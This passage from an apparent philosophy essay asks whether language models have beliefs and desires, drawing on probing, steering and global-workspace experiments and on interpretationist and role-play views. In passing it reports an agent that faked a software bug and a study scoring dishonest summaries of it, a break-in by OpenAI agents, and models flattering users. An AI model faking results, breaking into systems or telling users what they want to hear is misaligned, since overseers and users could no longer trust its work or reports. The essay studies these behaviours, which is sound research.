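They found that steering along the probes' directions "reliably changes downstream behavior". This is their most important result for a functionalist, because a state that had no effect on behaviour would fail this test. The result would support the guidance clause if steering changed the model's advice, but it adds little to earlier work if steering changed only a true-or-false verdict.

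Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it partly with calibrated probes. A probe is calibrated if three quarters of the sentences to which it gives a reading of 0.75 are true, and likewise for every other reading. A calibrated probe isn't necessarily coherent, though. Suppose a probe gives these readings for four true claims and their negations:

| Reading for the true claim | Reading for its negation | Sum |
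|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Three of the four sentences with a reading of 0.75 are true, and so is one of the four with a reading of 0.25, so the probe is perfectly calibrated. But the readings for two of the four pairs don't add up to 1.

They also tested coherence by training probes on one dataset and trying them on another. This tests whether the readings fit together if the new dataset contains negations of the old sentences, but it is closer to a test of uniformity if the new dataset only covers a different subject. A moderate score could therefore mean that the model's picture of the world is somewhat inconsistent, or that it is consistent but hard to read with one probe.

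On uniformity, they report that training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Ying and colleagues found something similar when they trained one probe on all their datasets. In both studies, training on many subjects at once favours whatever direction the subjects share, but the model may make little use of that direction. Researchers could test whether the model uses it by steering along it in each subject separately.

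Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. A direction in the running vector may mix signals from many parts of the network, while a head's output comes from that head alone. If steering one head changes what the model writes, researchers have a much better idea of where the relevant state is. However, minimal functionalism doesn't require a belief to be in one place, so a state spread over a dozen heads could be a belief if those heads together played the right role.

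### From steering to propositional attitudes

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support the view that models "can maintain propositional attitudes" on accounts such as minimal functionalism. This claim is conditional, so someone who rejects functionalism can accept it. A functionalist still has to ask whether the results show that models meet her conditions. The study provides some evidence for the content and guidance clauses, but its four tests barely examine the evidence and inference clauses.

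They also don't establish which attitude the model has, which Chalmers would require. Suppose a user writes, "Imagine the shop closes at nine. Could I go at eight?" A good assistant says yes. Some state in the model marks nine as the right closing time for this question, and weakening that state would probably change the answer. The state could fit the model's other answers in the conversation and work the same way for libraries and museums. But the model is only supposing that the shop closes at nine. If the user then asked when the shop really closes, a supposition should stop guiding the model's answers, while a belief should continue to guide them.

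A critic might also say that the functionalist has merely redefined the word "belief". *Deflating Deflationism* uses "F-belief" for a state that meets a lean functional definition, and replies that a model with F-beliefs has a real mental property, even if it lacks the experience or the rich connections of human belief. This seems right if the definition captures something that explains and predicts what the model does. But the argument can't show that any model meets the definition.

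These experiments come close to establishing belief if belief requires only a state that tracks truth and affects output. If the state must satisfy all four clauses, they provide about half of the evidence needed. They don't test for wanting or intending, so they can't support a claim about propositional attitudes in general.

### Whether one state serves many tasks

Ada uses the same belief about the shop to plan her trip and to advise a friend. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on whether a model's internal states can also be shared between tasks. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is about states that a model could put into words if asked. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these states to a plan about where to go shopping. A person can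 describe such a plan and reason about it, but can't do either with the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

To find such states, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation in the middle of the network affects the final running vectors, at the same position and later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

J and the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores together give a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging picks out states that the model could generally report, rather than ones that happened to produce the word in a single prompt.

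The researchers could steer along these directions with the usual formula, but they more often swapped two concepts. They measured how much of the activation lay along each concept's direction, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China" would end up with 0.5 of "France" and 3 of "China".

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for it was strongly active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". They also tested 50 prompts that each depended on an unstated step like this. The swap made the expected new answer the most likely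 one in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might have contained a trace of "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the unstated concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs.

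Another experiment tested more directly whether one state serves several tasks. The researchers took prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and made the same internal swap from "France" to "China" in each. The model answered as if the prompts were about China. The researchers repeated the test with months, animals and number words, using 16 kinds of question in all. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly active before the swap, perhaps because the model was representing it in some other way.

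For at least some concepts, changing a single part of these models seems to change several related answers together, which is not true of Blockhead. This is the best evidence so far that the models meet something like the inference clause.

It is less clear that the swap changes a belief. It was more as if the model had misread "France" as "China", and it didn't start to believe that Beijing is the capital of France. If Ada misreads "hardware shop" as "library" in a friend's message, she will reply with the library's closing time, but her beliefs about both places won't change. The spider example is closer to a change of belief, because the model had to work out which animal the prompt described, and after the swap it continued as if that animal were an ant.

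Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which concepts are active but not how the model connects them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" would fit both the thought that spiders have eight legs and the thought that they don't. An experiment on belief would have to change which proposition the model accepts without changing the concepts involved. Truth directions are more promising for this, but the steering studies described so far provide less evidence about whether one change affects many different tasks.

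### Tasks that bypass the state

The same paper describes a state that can be read during a task but plays no part in it. The researchers gave the model eight short passages without naming their language. With a Spanish passage, the direction for "Spanish" was active whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "French", the model identified the passage's language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

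Another test used passages with lines of roughly equal length. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, the model answered "46", and a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the model was only continuing the passage, it broke its lines at the right length even with the swap.

So if the model believes that the passage is in Spanish, the state that lets it say so is different from the one that keeps it writing in Spanish. A functionalist can accept this. Many people speak their first language well without being able to state its grammatical rules, and few philosophers would insist that every such skill rests on an ordinary belief. But she shouldn't call a task automatic just because the swap didn't affect it, since then no result could count against her view. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't yet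 predict which tasks will depend on the states they found.

To test what happens without these states, they also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and it could still classify the sentiment of a passage or answer multiple-choice questions. Its translations and summaries became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Since many abilities survived, general damage can't explain the drop in reasoning.

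A further experiment tested whether changing what a model would say also changes what it does. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise a search for software bugs in which an agent had found none and faked one. The training reduced the average dishonesty score of its summaries from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but the same removal made no difference to the score of the model without this training.

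Training the model in what to say thus changed how it behaved when nobody asked it to say anything, largely through states the researchers could identify. In the drug experiment, by contrast, the reason a model gave for its choice was often not the one that determined it. The result was weaker on a second honesty test, where removing the relevant directions undid only part of the improvement.

All these results come from Anthropic's work on its own models. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the findings in relation to their theory of consciousness. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers during the work, and some of the later findings came partly in response. Their scrutiny is valuable, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments. Gurnee and colleagues take no position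 on whether the models have experiences, and a minimal functionalist doesn't need to either.

### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede object to the method of finding an internal state and checking it against a list of what beliefs do. They argue that such tests isolate the state, even though its role may become clear only in the varied situations where the model is used. They borrow this argument from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

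Some fish, for example, find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had studied the nervous system of these fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mainly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce much more local ones. After switching to local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

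Lists of short sentences like "China is bigger than the Vatican" might mislead researchers about language models in the same way. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions changed when they added a question, which gives this worry some support.

Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find only the concepts they look for. In the Othello experiments, labelling the board in terms of black and white gave very different results from labelling it from the current player's point of view. A model's beliefs might also be fragmented, with some appearing only in certain contexts. A study that used only one kind of prompt would then miss some of them.

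Friedman and Duede propose instead to treat a language model as a participant in conversations and see how it behaves as the conversations vary. Researchers can change its training or standing instructions, the type of request, the tools it can use, and how much has already been said, then record what it writes and which tools it chooses. Friedman and Duede want these tests to be severe, meaning that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail them if it were false.

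As an example, Friedman and Duede describe a study by Geng and colleagues in which models gave their views on issues such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated an issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices often shifted. This matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation, and Friedman and Duede point out that the finding is useful even if models have no beliefs.

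Smolin and Wilder also start from behaviour but keep the notion of belief, inferring a model's degree of belief from its answers. They tested their method on screening for kidney disease, on forecasts of social science experiments, and on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. They conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings. An interpretationist could reasonably attribute beliefs to the models on that basis, without further evidence about their internal states.

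A minimal functionalist can't tell whether two abilities depend on the same state, because behaviour alone doesn't show how many states produce it. Before the swap, Sonnet 4.5 named the language of the Spanish passage correctly and continued it in good Spanish. Both seemed to come from the same knowledge, and only the intervention showed that they depended on different states. The spider experiment is also a good test by Friedman and Duede's own standard of severe testing, because if the state for "spider" had played no part in producing the answer, swapping it for "ant" would almost certainly not have changed eight legs to six.

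Researchers can also intervene in realistic settings. Friedman and Duede accept that work on a model's internals is worth pursuing, and deny only that it makes up all, or even most, of the inquiry. Cappelen and Dever go further, arguing that such work is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. But the objection still has force against the existing experiments, most of which use short prompts written for the experiment.

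Researchers could use the distinction between belief and acceptance to combine the two approaches. An agent might read in two conversations that a shop closes at six, but be told in one that a late parcel would be a minor nuisance and in the other that it would ruin the customer. A careful agent would book an earlier courier when more is at stake. Its internal state for the closing time would look like a belief if it stayed at six in both conversations, and more like acceptance if it moved to half past five when the stakes were higher. The researchers could then change the state from six to five. If the agent believed that the shop closed at five, it should book both couriers an hour earlier and still leave a larger safety margin for the more important parcel.

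## Whether models want anything, and who would be doing the wanting

An agent that books an earlier courier because a late parcel would ruin the customer seems both to want something and to believe something. If it didn't care whether the parcel arrived on time, its belief about the closing time would give it no reason to choose one courier over another. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defined belief and desire together for this reason. On his account, someone who wants P is disposed to do what would make P happen if her beliefs were true. Someone who believes P is disposed to do what would get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true.

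### Believing without wanting

Suppose Ada becomes so depressed that she no longer wants anything, and her belief that the shop closes at six has no effect on what she does. Most people would say she still believes it. A minimal functionalist can agree, because if Ada came to want screws again, she would use the belief to get to the shop in time. Functional definitions cover what a system would do in circumstances it hasn't met, which is how Block ruled out the bucket of water. So the guidance clause requires a believer to be able to have goals, but not to have one at every moment.

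The system has to have this capacity itself. A printed timetable can guide a journey, but the traveller does the wanting and the planning. A base model is hard to classify. If it continues a story about a customer who urgently needs screws, it will probably make him hurry, but perhaps only because that is what usually happens in such stories. An assistant asked to plan an afternoon around the shop's hours comes closer to having a goal, because it has to fit the rest of the plan around that request.

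A minimal account of desire could follow the account of belief. A system would want p if it had an internal state with the content p that led it to do whatever it believed would bring p about, until it believed p was true. Researchers could test for such a state by blocking the usual route to the goal. For example, if a courier firm has no vans available at five, an agent that wants a parcel delivered will try another firm or ask the shop to stay open, whereas one that is only following a routine will repeat the failed booking or give up.

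A model doesn't necessarily want whatever its training rewards. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because that taste helped their ancestors survive, but people eat cake because they like it. Similarly, developers may reward a model for answers that raters approve of without the model wanting anyone's approval.

People often call a model sycophantic when it agrees with its users too readily. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) prefers "complacent", arguing that a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, while language models have no interests, no concept of advantage and no social goals. But whether a model has social goals is partly an empirical question. If a model gives way to please a user who wrongly insists that a shop closes at five, it should correct a user who makes the same claim but says she loves being corrected. If it gives way to both, its agreement looks more like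 a habit.

### Whether writing text counts as action

Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies to the objection that a chatbot can't act on a desire because it can't do physical things like walk to a shop. First, developers have already connected language models to robots. Google's PaLM-E, for instance, could find a bag of crisps among other objects and pick it up when a user asked in writing. Second, people do a great deal by text. Someone who could communicate only by typing could still order screws, settle a quarrel or resign from a job, and nobody would doubt that she had beliefs and desires.

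The second reply shows that text can be a means of acting, but producing text isn't always acting, since a printer does it too. Frankish points out that people converse for reasons. Someone who asks a question typically wants to know something and believes that the other person may know it. So whether a chatbot's answer is an action depends on whether the chatbot has a reason for giving it, which again raises the question of whether it has desires. If a model writes "Six" only because that is the most likely next word, and not to achieve any goal, its answer is no more an action than a printer's output is.

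The model itself only produces probabilities for the next word, and a separate program uses them to pick the word. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore think that questions about representation are mainly about the model, and questions about action mainly about the chatbot that developers build around it.

### Evidence from games and coding agents

For interpretationists, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Interpretationists therefore attribute beliefs and desires only when a system's behaviour is complex and stable enough that they explain it best. Representationalists require internal states with the right contents, but those states must also guide behaviour in a stable way.

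Goldstein and Levinstein take part of their evidence on action from a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, in which versions of ChatGPT played economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The GPT-3 version tended to make more generous offers as proposer after it had played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its offers, but it tended to ask for less as responder after it had played the proposer.

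Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The result seems to be weak evidence of desire. A player who has learned what it is like to receive a poor offer may have good reason to offer more, but a model could also change its offer because text from the earlier round is still in its prompt. The evidence would be stronger if the models had found different ways to reach the same goal as the rules changed. The models tested are also old by now.

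Coding agents provide newer and better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents break large tasks into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write a list of steps and follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. People explain unwanted behaviour in the same way. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explained a break-in by a group of OpenAI's agents mainly by what the agents seemed to be trying to find out.

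Goldstein and Levinstein mention three reasons for caution about coding agents, one of which is that users set the agents' goals. But if Ada wants to help her brother and he asks her to buy screws, his request can give her a desire to buy them. An agent's goal could likewise depend on a standing disposition to do what its user asks, and researchers would then have to find out whether that disposition amounts to a desire.

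Another reason is that many agents begin each session with no memory of the last, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. This matters little on the minimal account, on which even a brief state can be a belief. It also doesn't apply to agents that keep notes between sessions.

The most serious reason comes from Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence an agent, and it may have no settled order of priority among them. People have conflicting desires too. Ada may want both to save money and to get home early, but her choices usually show roughly how much she would pay to get home early. If an agent spends twenty pounds to save an hour in one conversation and refuses to spend two in the next, and only the wording of the request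 has changed, no single set of desires explains both choices.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. The first of their two replies is that every conversation produces a separate agent. If someone asks a model for poetry one day and plays chess with it the next, the agent in the chess conversation wants to win but has no interest in poetry.

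The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour, and that a model which gives different people different answers is saying things it doesn't believe. This could be true, but almost any answer pleases someone, so the hypothesis needs evidence besides the answers. If a model told one user that the closing time was six and another that it was five, while its internal state for the closing time stayed at six, that would be some evidence that it was telling the second user what he wanted to hear.

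They find the evidence on action inconclusive, even with coding agents included. They expect the question to become easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything that goes on inside a model. Such work might resemble the experiments that swapped "spider" for "ant", although those experiments changed what the model was reasoning about and not what it was trying to achieve.

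### Agents that keep their plans in English

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents have beliefs and desires on nearly every major theory. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated village called Smallville in 2023. The agents perceived the village and acted in it entirely through written descriptions.

Each agent started with a short biography that gave its job, relationships and goals. It recorded its observations as ordinary English sentences in a file called the memory stream. The file soon became too long to read in full, so the agent used a language model, GPT-3.5, to score each memory's importance and pick out those relevant to its situation. It also used the model to draw general conclusions from the memories, such as what it valued, and then to plan its day. It added these conclusions and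 plans to the file, and could revise a plan if something unexpected happened.

One agent's biography included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of the village, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. It would be hard to say what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's belief that p with a sentence in its memory stream that means that p, and its desire for p with a sentence such as "You desire that p". They argue that this proposal fits several theories of belief and desire. It fits Stalnaker's definitions because the agent tends to do what would make the party a success if its memories were true. An interpretationist can make sense of the agent's behavior by attributing the goal to it. Some philosophers think that a desire also directs attention,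 and the agents consult their goals when deciding which new observations deserve notice. Representationalists can treat the sentences themselves as the mental representations their theory requires.

The argument doesn't succeed on every theory. Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes felt reactions, so an agent that feels nothing could at most be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an agent without feelings would want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that someone could act purely out of duty and take no pleasure in it. That seems right, but such a person can presumably feel pleasure about other things, so the example doesn't show that something with no feelings could have desires.

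These agents are especially useful to a minimal functionalist because the relevant states are easy to find and change. If a researcher changed the date of the party in the file, an agent that believed the file should invite people for the new date, plan the shopping around it and correct a guest who had the old one. The designers built the notes to work this way, but that doesn't matter to a functionalist, who classifies a state by what it does, regardless of its origin.

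The agents' design doesn't guarantee that the notes always play this role, so being in the file isn't enough to make a sentence a belief. A note has an effect only if the agent retrieves it. If the model never selects "the shop closes at six" when the agent is planning a trip there, the sentence doesn't affect the plan. The file may well also contain claims that the agent shouldn't accept, such as a neighbour's remark that the shop closes at four.

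### Real patterns and quasi-beliefs

Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of interpretationism about ChatGPT that they call objective interpretationism. In an exchange with the writer of the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein explains it by comparing beliefs and desires to tectonic plates. He thinks tectonic plates exist if the best geological theory includes them because they help to explain what geologists observe, and that beliefs and desires likewise exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them. On this view, ChatGPT would really want something if the best explanation of its behaviour included that desire, even if it had no structured representation of its goal.

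The comparison with geology can also count against the view. The newsletter's writer replies that we believe in tectonic plates because the best explanation treats them as things with causes and effects. Geologists claim that plates exist, not just that earthquakes happen as if they did. If beliefs and desires are like plates in this respect, we should expect something in ChatGPT that plays this causal role, which is close to what a minimal functionalist requires.

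In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a term for discussing a model's behaviour without settling this dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that p if an observer can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, and quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists would say that a quasi-belief is a belief, but Chalmers uses the term without taking a position on that. A programmer can say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and so predict which functions it will use, without deciding whether it believes anything. Chalmers thinks that current models behave consistently enough in many areas to have a large number of quasi-beliefs, even if they have none where their answers are too erratic.

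In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) worries that the term applies too easily. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, kept asking people about themselves, so one could say it quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon feels that a language model differs from ELIZA in kind, not just degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a quasi-belief is a belief. Chalmers could reply that ELIZA's behaviour supports very few such interpretations, because ELIZA only turned what people told it into another question. But Blockhead would have quasi-beliefs as rich as Aunt Bertha's beliefs, so the term can't mark the difference that matters to a minimal functionalist.

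### The model as an actor

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a grumpy shopkeeper, and it writes, "I want to go home." Nobody would conclude that the chatbot wants to go home. Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that role play is a useful way to think about everything a chatbot says, including what it says as a helpful assistant. People could still use words like "believes" and "wants" to predict its replies, as they do with characters in a novel.

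In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan describes the underlying model as a simulator that generates many possible characters at once. After the line "I want to go home", the next sentence could come from a shopkeeper with tired feet or one with a sick child. The model assigns some probability to each continuation, and the words the program selects narrow down which character is speaking.

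*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) considers the claim that a chatbot's mental states exist only in the fiction, a stronger claim that Shanahan and colleagues avoid making. Some of what chatbots say fits this claim well. A version of Claude that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine said that it had visited an address in person, and that it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. These statements make sense as part of a character, but the system could do none of these things. Imitation of human writers could also explain why models talk about their feelings.

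But Shevlin points out that role play normally involves an actor. When an improvising actor's character sounds angry, we think the actor intends to portray anger, even though nobody is angry. That intention explains what the character says, and an audience can predict fictional characters because real people with minds create them. If there is no mind behind the chatbot, defenders of the fiction view have to explain why treating its character as a person works so well.

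They might compare the chatbot to the Surrealist game exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a text after seeing only a piece of what came before. The result can be striking even though nobody intended it. Shevlin thinks the comparison suits base models better than assistants, because base models drift from one voice to another while assistants keep to a fairly steady character. Assistants also do things outside the conversation, such as searching the web.

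An actor who plays a waiter and carries real soup to a real table has served someone. Similarly, the parcel agent may be playing a helpful assistant, but the courier it books is real. The booking has causes inside the agent, and a minimal functionalist can ask whether those causes include a state that works like a desire, whatever the agent calls itself. A novel offers nothing comparable to examine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* makes a similar contrast with Frodo, who never affects readers himself, though Tolkien's story does. A language model responds to the particular words a user types, so the essay calls it a virtual entity rather than a fictional one.

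Shanahan accepts that the gap between playing a role and having the attitudes can narrow. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he writes that the need for caution about the word "belief" gradually lessens as developers add capabilities, up to a robot that sees its surroundings and acts on them. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, he suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might likewise lessen the need for caution about attributing needs and desires. His objection to artificial believers could therefore weaken as systems change, and agents now in use already have some of these features.

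### A character without an actor

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, propose that a character could have a mind even if nothing behind it does. They start with a case where attributing a mind to the character would be a mistake. In a game of Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a long-winded bard. Callum can predict the game quite well by thinking about what the queen wants, but he can do at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and knows what her queen is like. That explanation needs only the two players' minds, rather than four minds, and it still works when someone steps out of character to argue about the rules.

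With a chatbot, the equivalent explanation would treat the underlying model as the player. Keeling and Street think this fails, partly because several models may contribute to one conversation. They also cite early experiments by Marks and colleagues, which suggest that outside the usual exchange between user and assistant, a post-trained model behaves much like a base model and shows no coherent psychology of its own.

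Keeling and Street argue that the user does more than imagine the character's mind, because the character's replies can test what the user attributes to it. In the film *Cast Away*, the castaway imagines a mind for Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face, which never replies. If his brother joined him on the island and each privately wrote down what Wilson would think of a new raft, they would have no reason to agree. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request, however, can make the request and find out. Keeling and Street conclude that, if interpretationism is true, the character plausibly does have mental states, since attributing them to it predicts the conversation better than any alternative.

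Keeling and Street don't argue for interpretationism itself, and a minimal functionalist needs more than the fact that talk of the character's beliefs predicts its replies. A state that belongs to the character has to carry a belief from one reply to the next. They mention research by Sofroniew and colleagues that illustrates how hard it is to tell whose state it is. Models have directions in their activations for emotions such as anger, but these mark which emotion matters at a given point in the text and don't by themselves track who has it. A state for "wants to leave early" might likewise belong to the assistant, or it might describe the user or a shopkeeper in a story.

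The assistant is also only one of the characters a model can produce. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies this default character by changing models' activations to steer them away from it. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge, it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate one. When steered away from the assistant, it called itself the gavel and the scale of justice. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the ordinary assistant still distinguishes itself from a part it is playing, and that steering can remove this distinction.

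### Two conversations that disagree

On Monday, a user pastes the hardware shop's web page into a conversation and asks whether the shop closes at six. The model says yes. On Tuesday, another user starts a new conversation with the same model, pastes a message from a neighbour who has just seen a new notice giving the closing time as five, and asks the same question. The model says no. Assume that each answer comes from a state that meets all four clauses. What the model believes about the shop then depends on what we take the believer to be:

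| Possible believer | On Monday | On Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing about this shop | Nothing about this shop |
| The running conversation | It closes at six | It closes at five, but this is a new believer |
| The assistant character | It closes at six | It closes at five, with no memory of Monday |
| An agent with a lasting memory | It closes at six | It closes at five, if it has updated its note |

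The weights are the same on both days, and we can suppose they contain nothing about this small shop. They do dispose the model to answer yes after reading the web page and no after reading the message. But Ada also had the capacity to learn the closing time before she saw the sign, and she didn't yet believe it.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument that would more generally rule out beliefs in the weights. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that people ought to change a belief given strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. Since the weights stay fixed while a model runs, they can't respond to anything a user says. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still learn within a conversation, so its activations could include beliefs even if its weights contain only fixed representations. On that view, the weights might store the fact that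 Paris is the capital of France, but it would count as a belief only when the model used it.

If the believer is the running conversation, conflicting beliefs in Monday's and Tuesday's conversations are not a contradiction, because they belong to two believers with different information. Chalmers favours something like this view. He argues that people who use a language model talk to a virtual entity tied to a single thread of conversation and its memory, not to the model in the abstract or to a particular piece of hardware. Goldstein and Lederman also treat each conversation as roughly one agent.

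The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion in such conversations is an illusion. He objects that a company may process one message in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and another in Texas, and that only the written record carries over. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers with Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines in many places. A customer who adds a hammer on her phone and nails on her laptop still has a single cart with both in it.

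The cart doesn't fully answer Birch, because a belief has to do more than stay on a list. But the written record also lets the model recover conclusions it reached and never wrote down, since copies in Vancouver and Virginia that are given the same text will compute practically the same activations, including those for the unwritten conclusions. Keeling and Street use a related point about duplicates against Birch, but accept that it helps less if the company switches to a smaller model halfway through the conversation. The smaller model can still read that the shop closes at six, but it may not work out everything the larger one had worked out from it.

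Treating each conversation as a separate believer undermines many tests of consistency, because they put reworded questions to a model in separate conversations. Two conflicting answers would then show that two believers disagree, not that either is incoherent. A model that answered at random would be countless believers with firm and different opinions. To avoid that result, someone who holds this view has to look for consistency within each conversation, for instance by asking several questions about the shop in Monday's conversation.

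The result is odder if the believer is the assistant character. If the same character appears in both conversations, it believes on Monday that the shop closes at six and on Tuesday that it closes at five, without having changed its mind. Thousands of people may be talking to it at any moment, so it could hold both beliefs at once. It is probably better to think of the character as a type, like the friendly receptionist at every branch of a hotel chain. Each receptionist has her own beliefs about who is staying that night, but they all want the guests to be comfortable. Similarly, a model's more general aims, such as being helpful, may belong to the character, while its belief about the shop belongs to a single conversation.

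An agent with a lasting memory can keep a belief from one conversation to the next and revise it, which neither the weights nor a single conversation can do. If it saved a note on Monday that the shop closes at six, it should read the note on Tuesday, see that the neighbour's message is more recent, and write a new note. It would then have changed its mind, as Ada does when she sees the notice in the window. It might instead keep both notes and book couriers according to whichever it retrieves. In that case nobody could explain the conflict by saying that two believers had seen different evidence, because one agent had all the evidence and failed to put it together.
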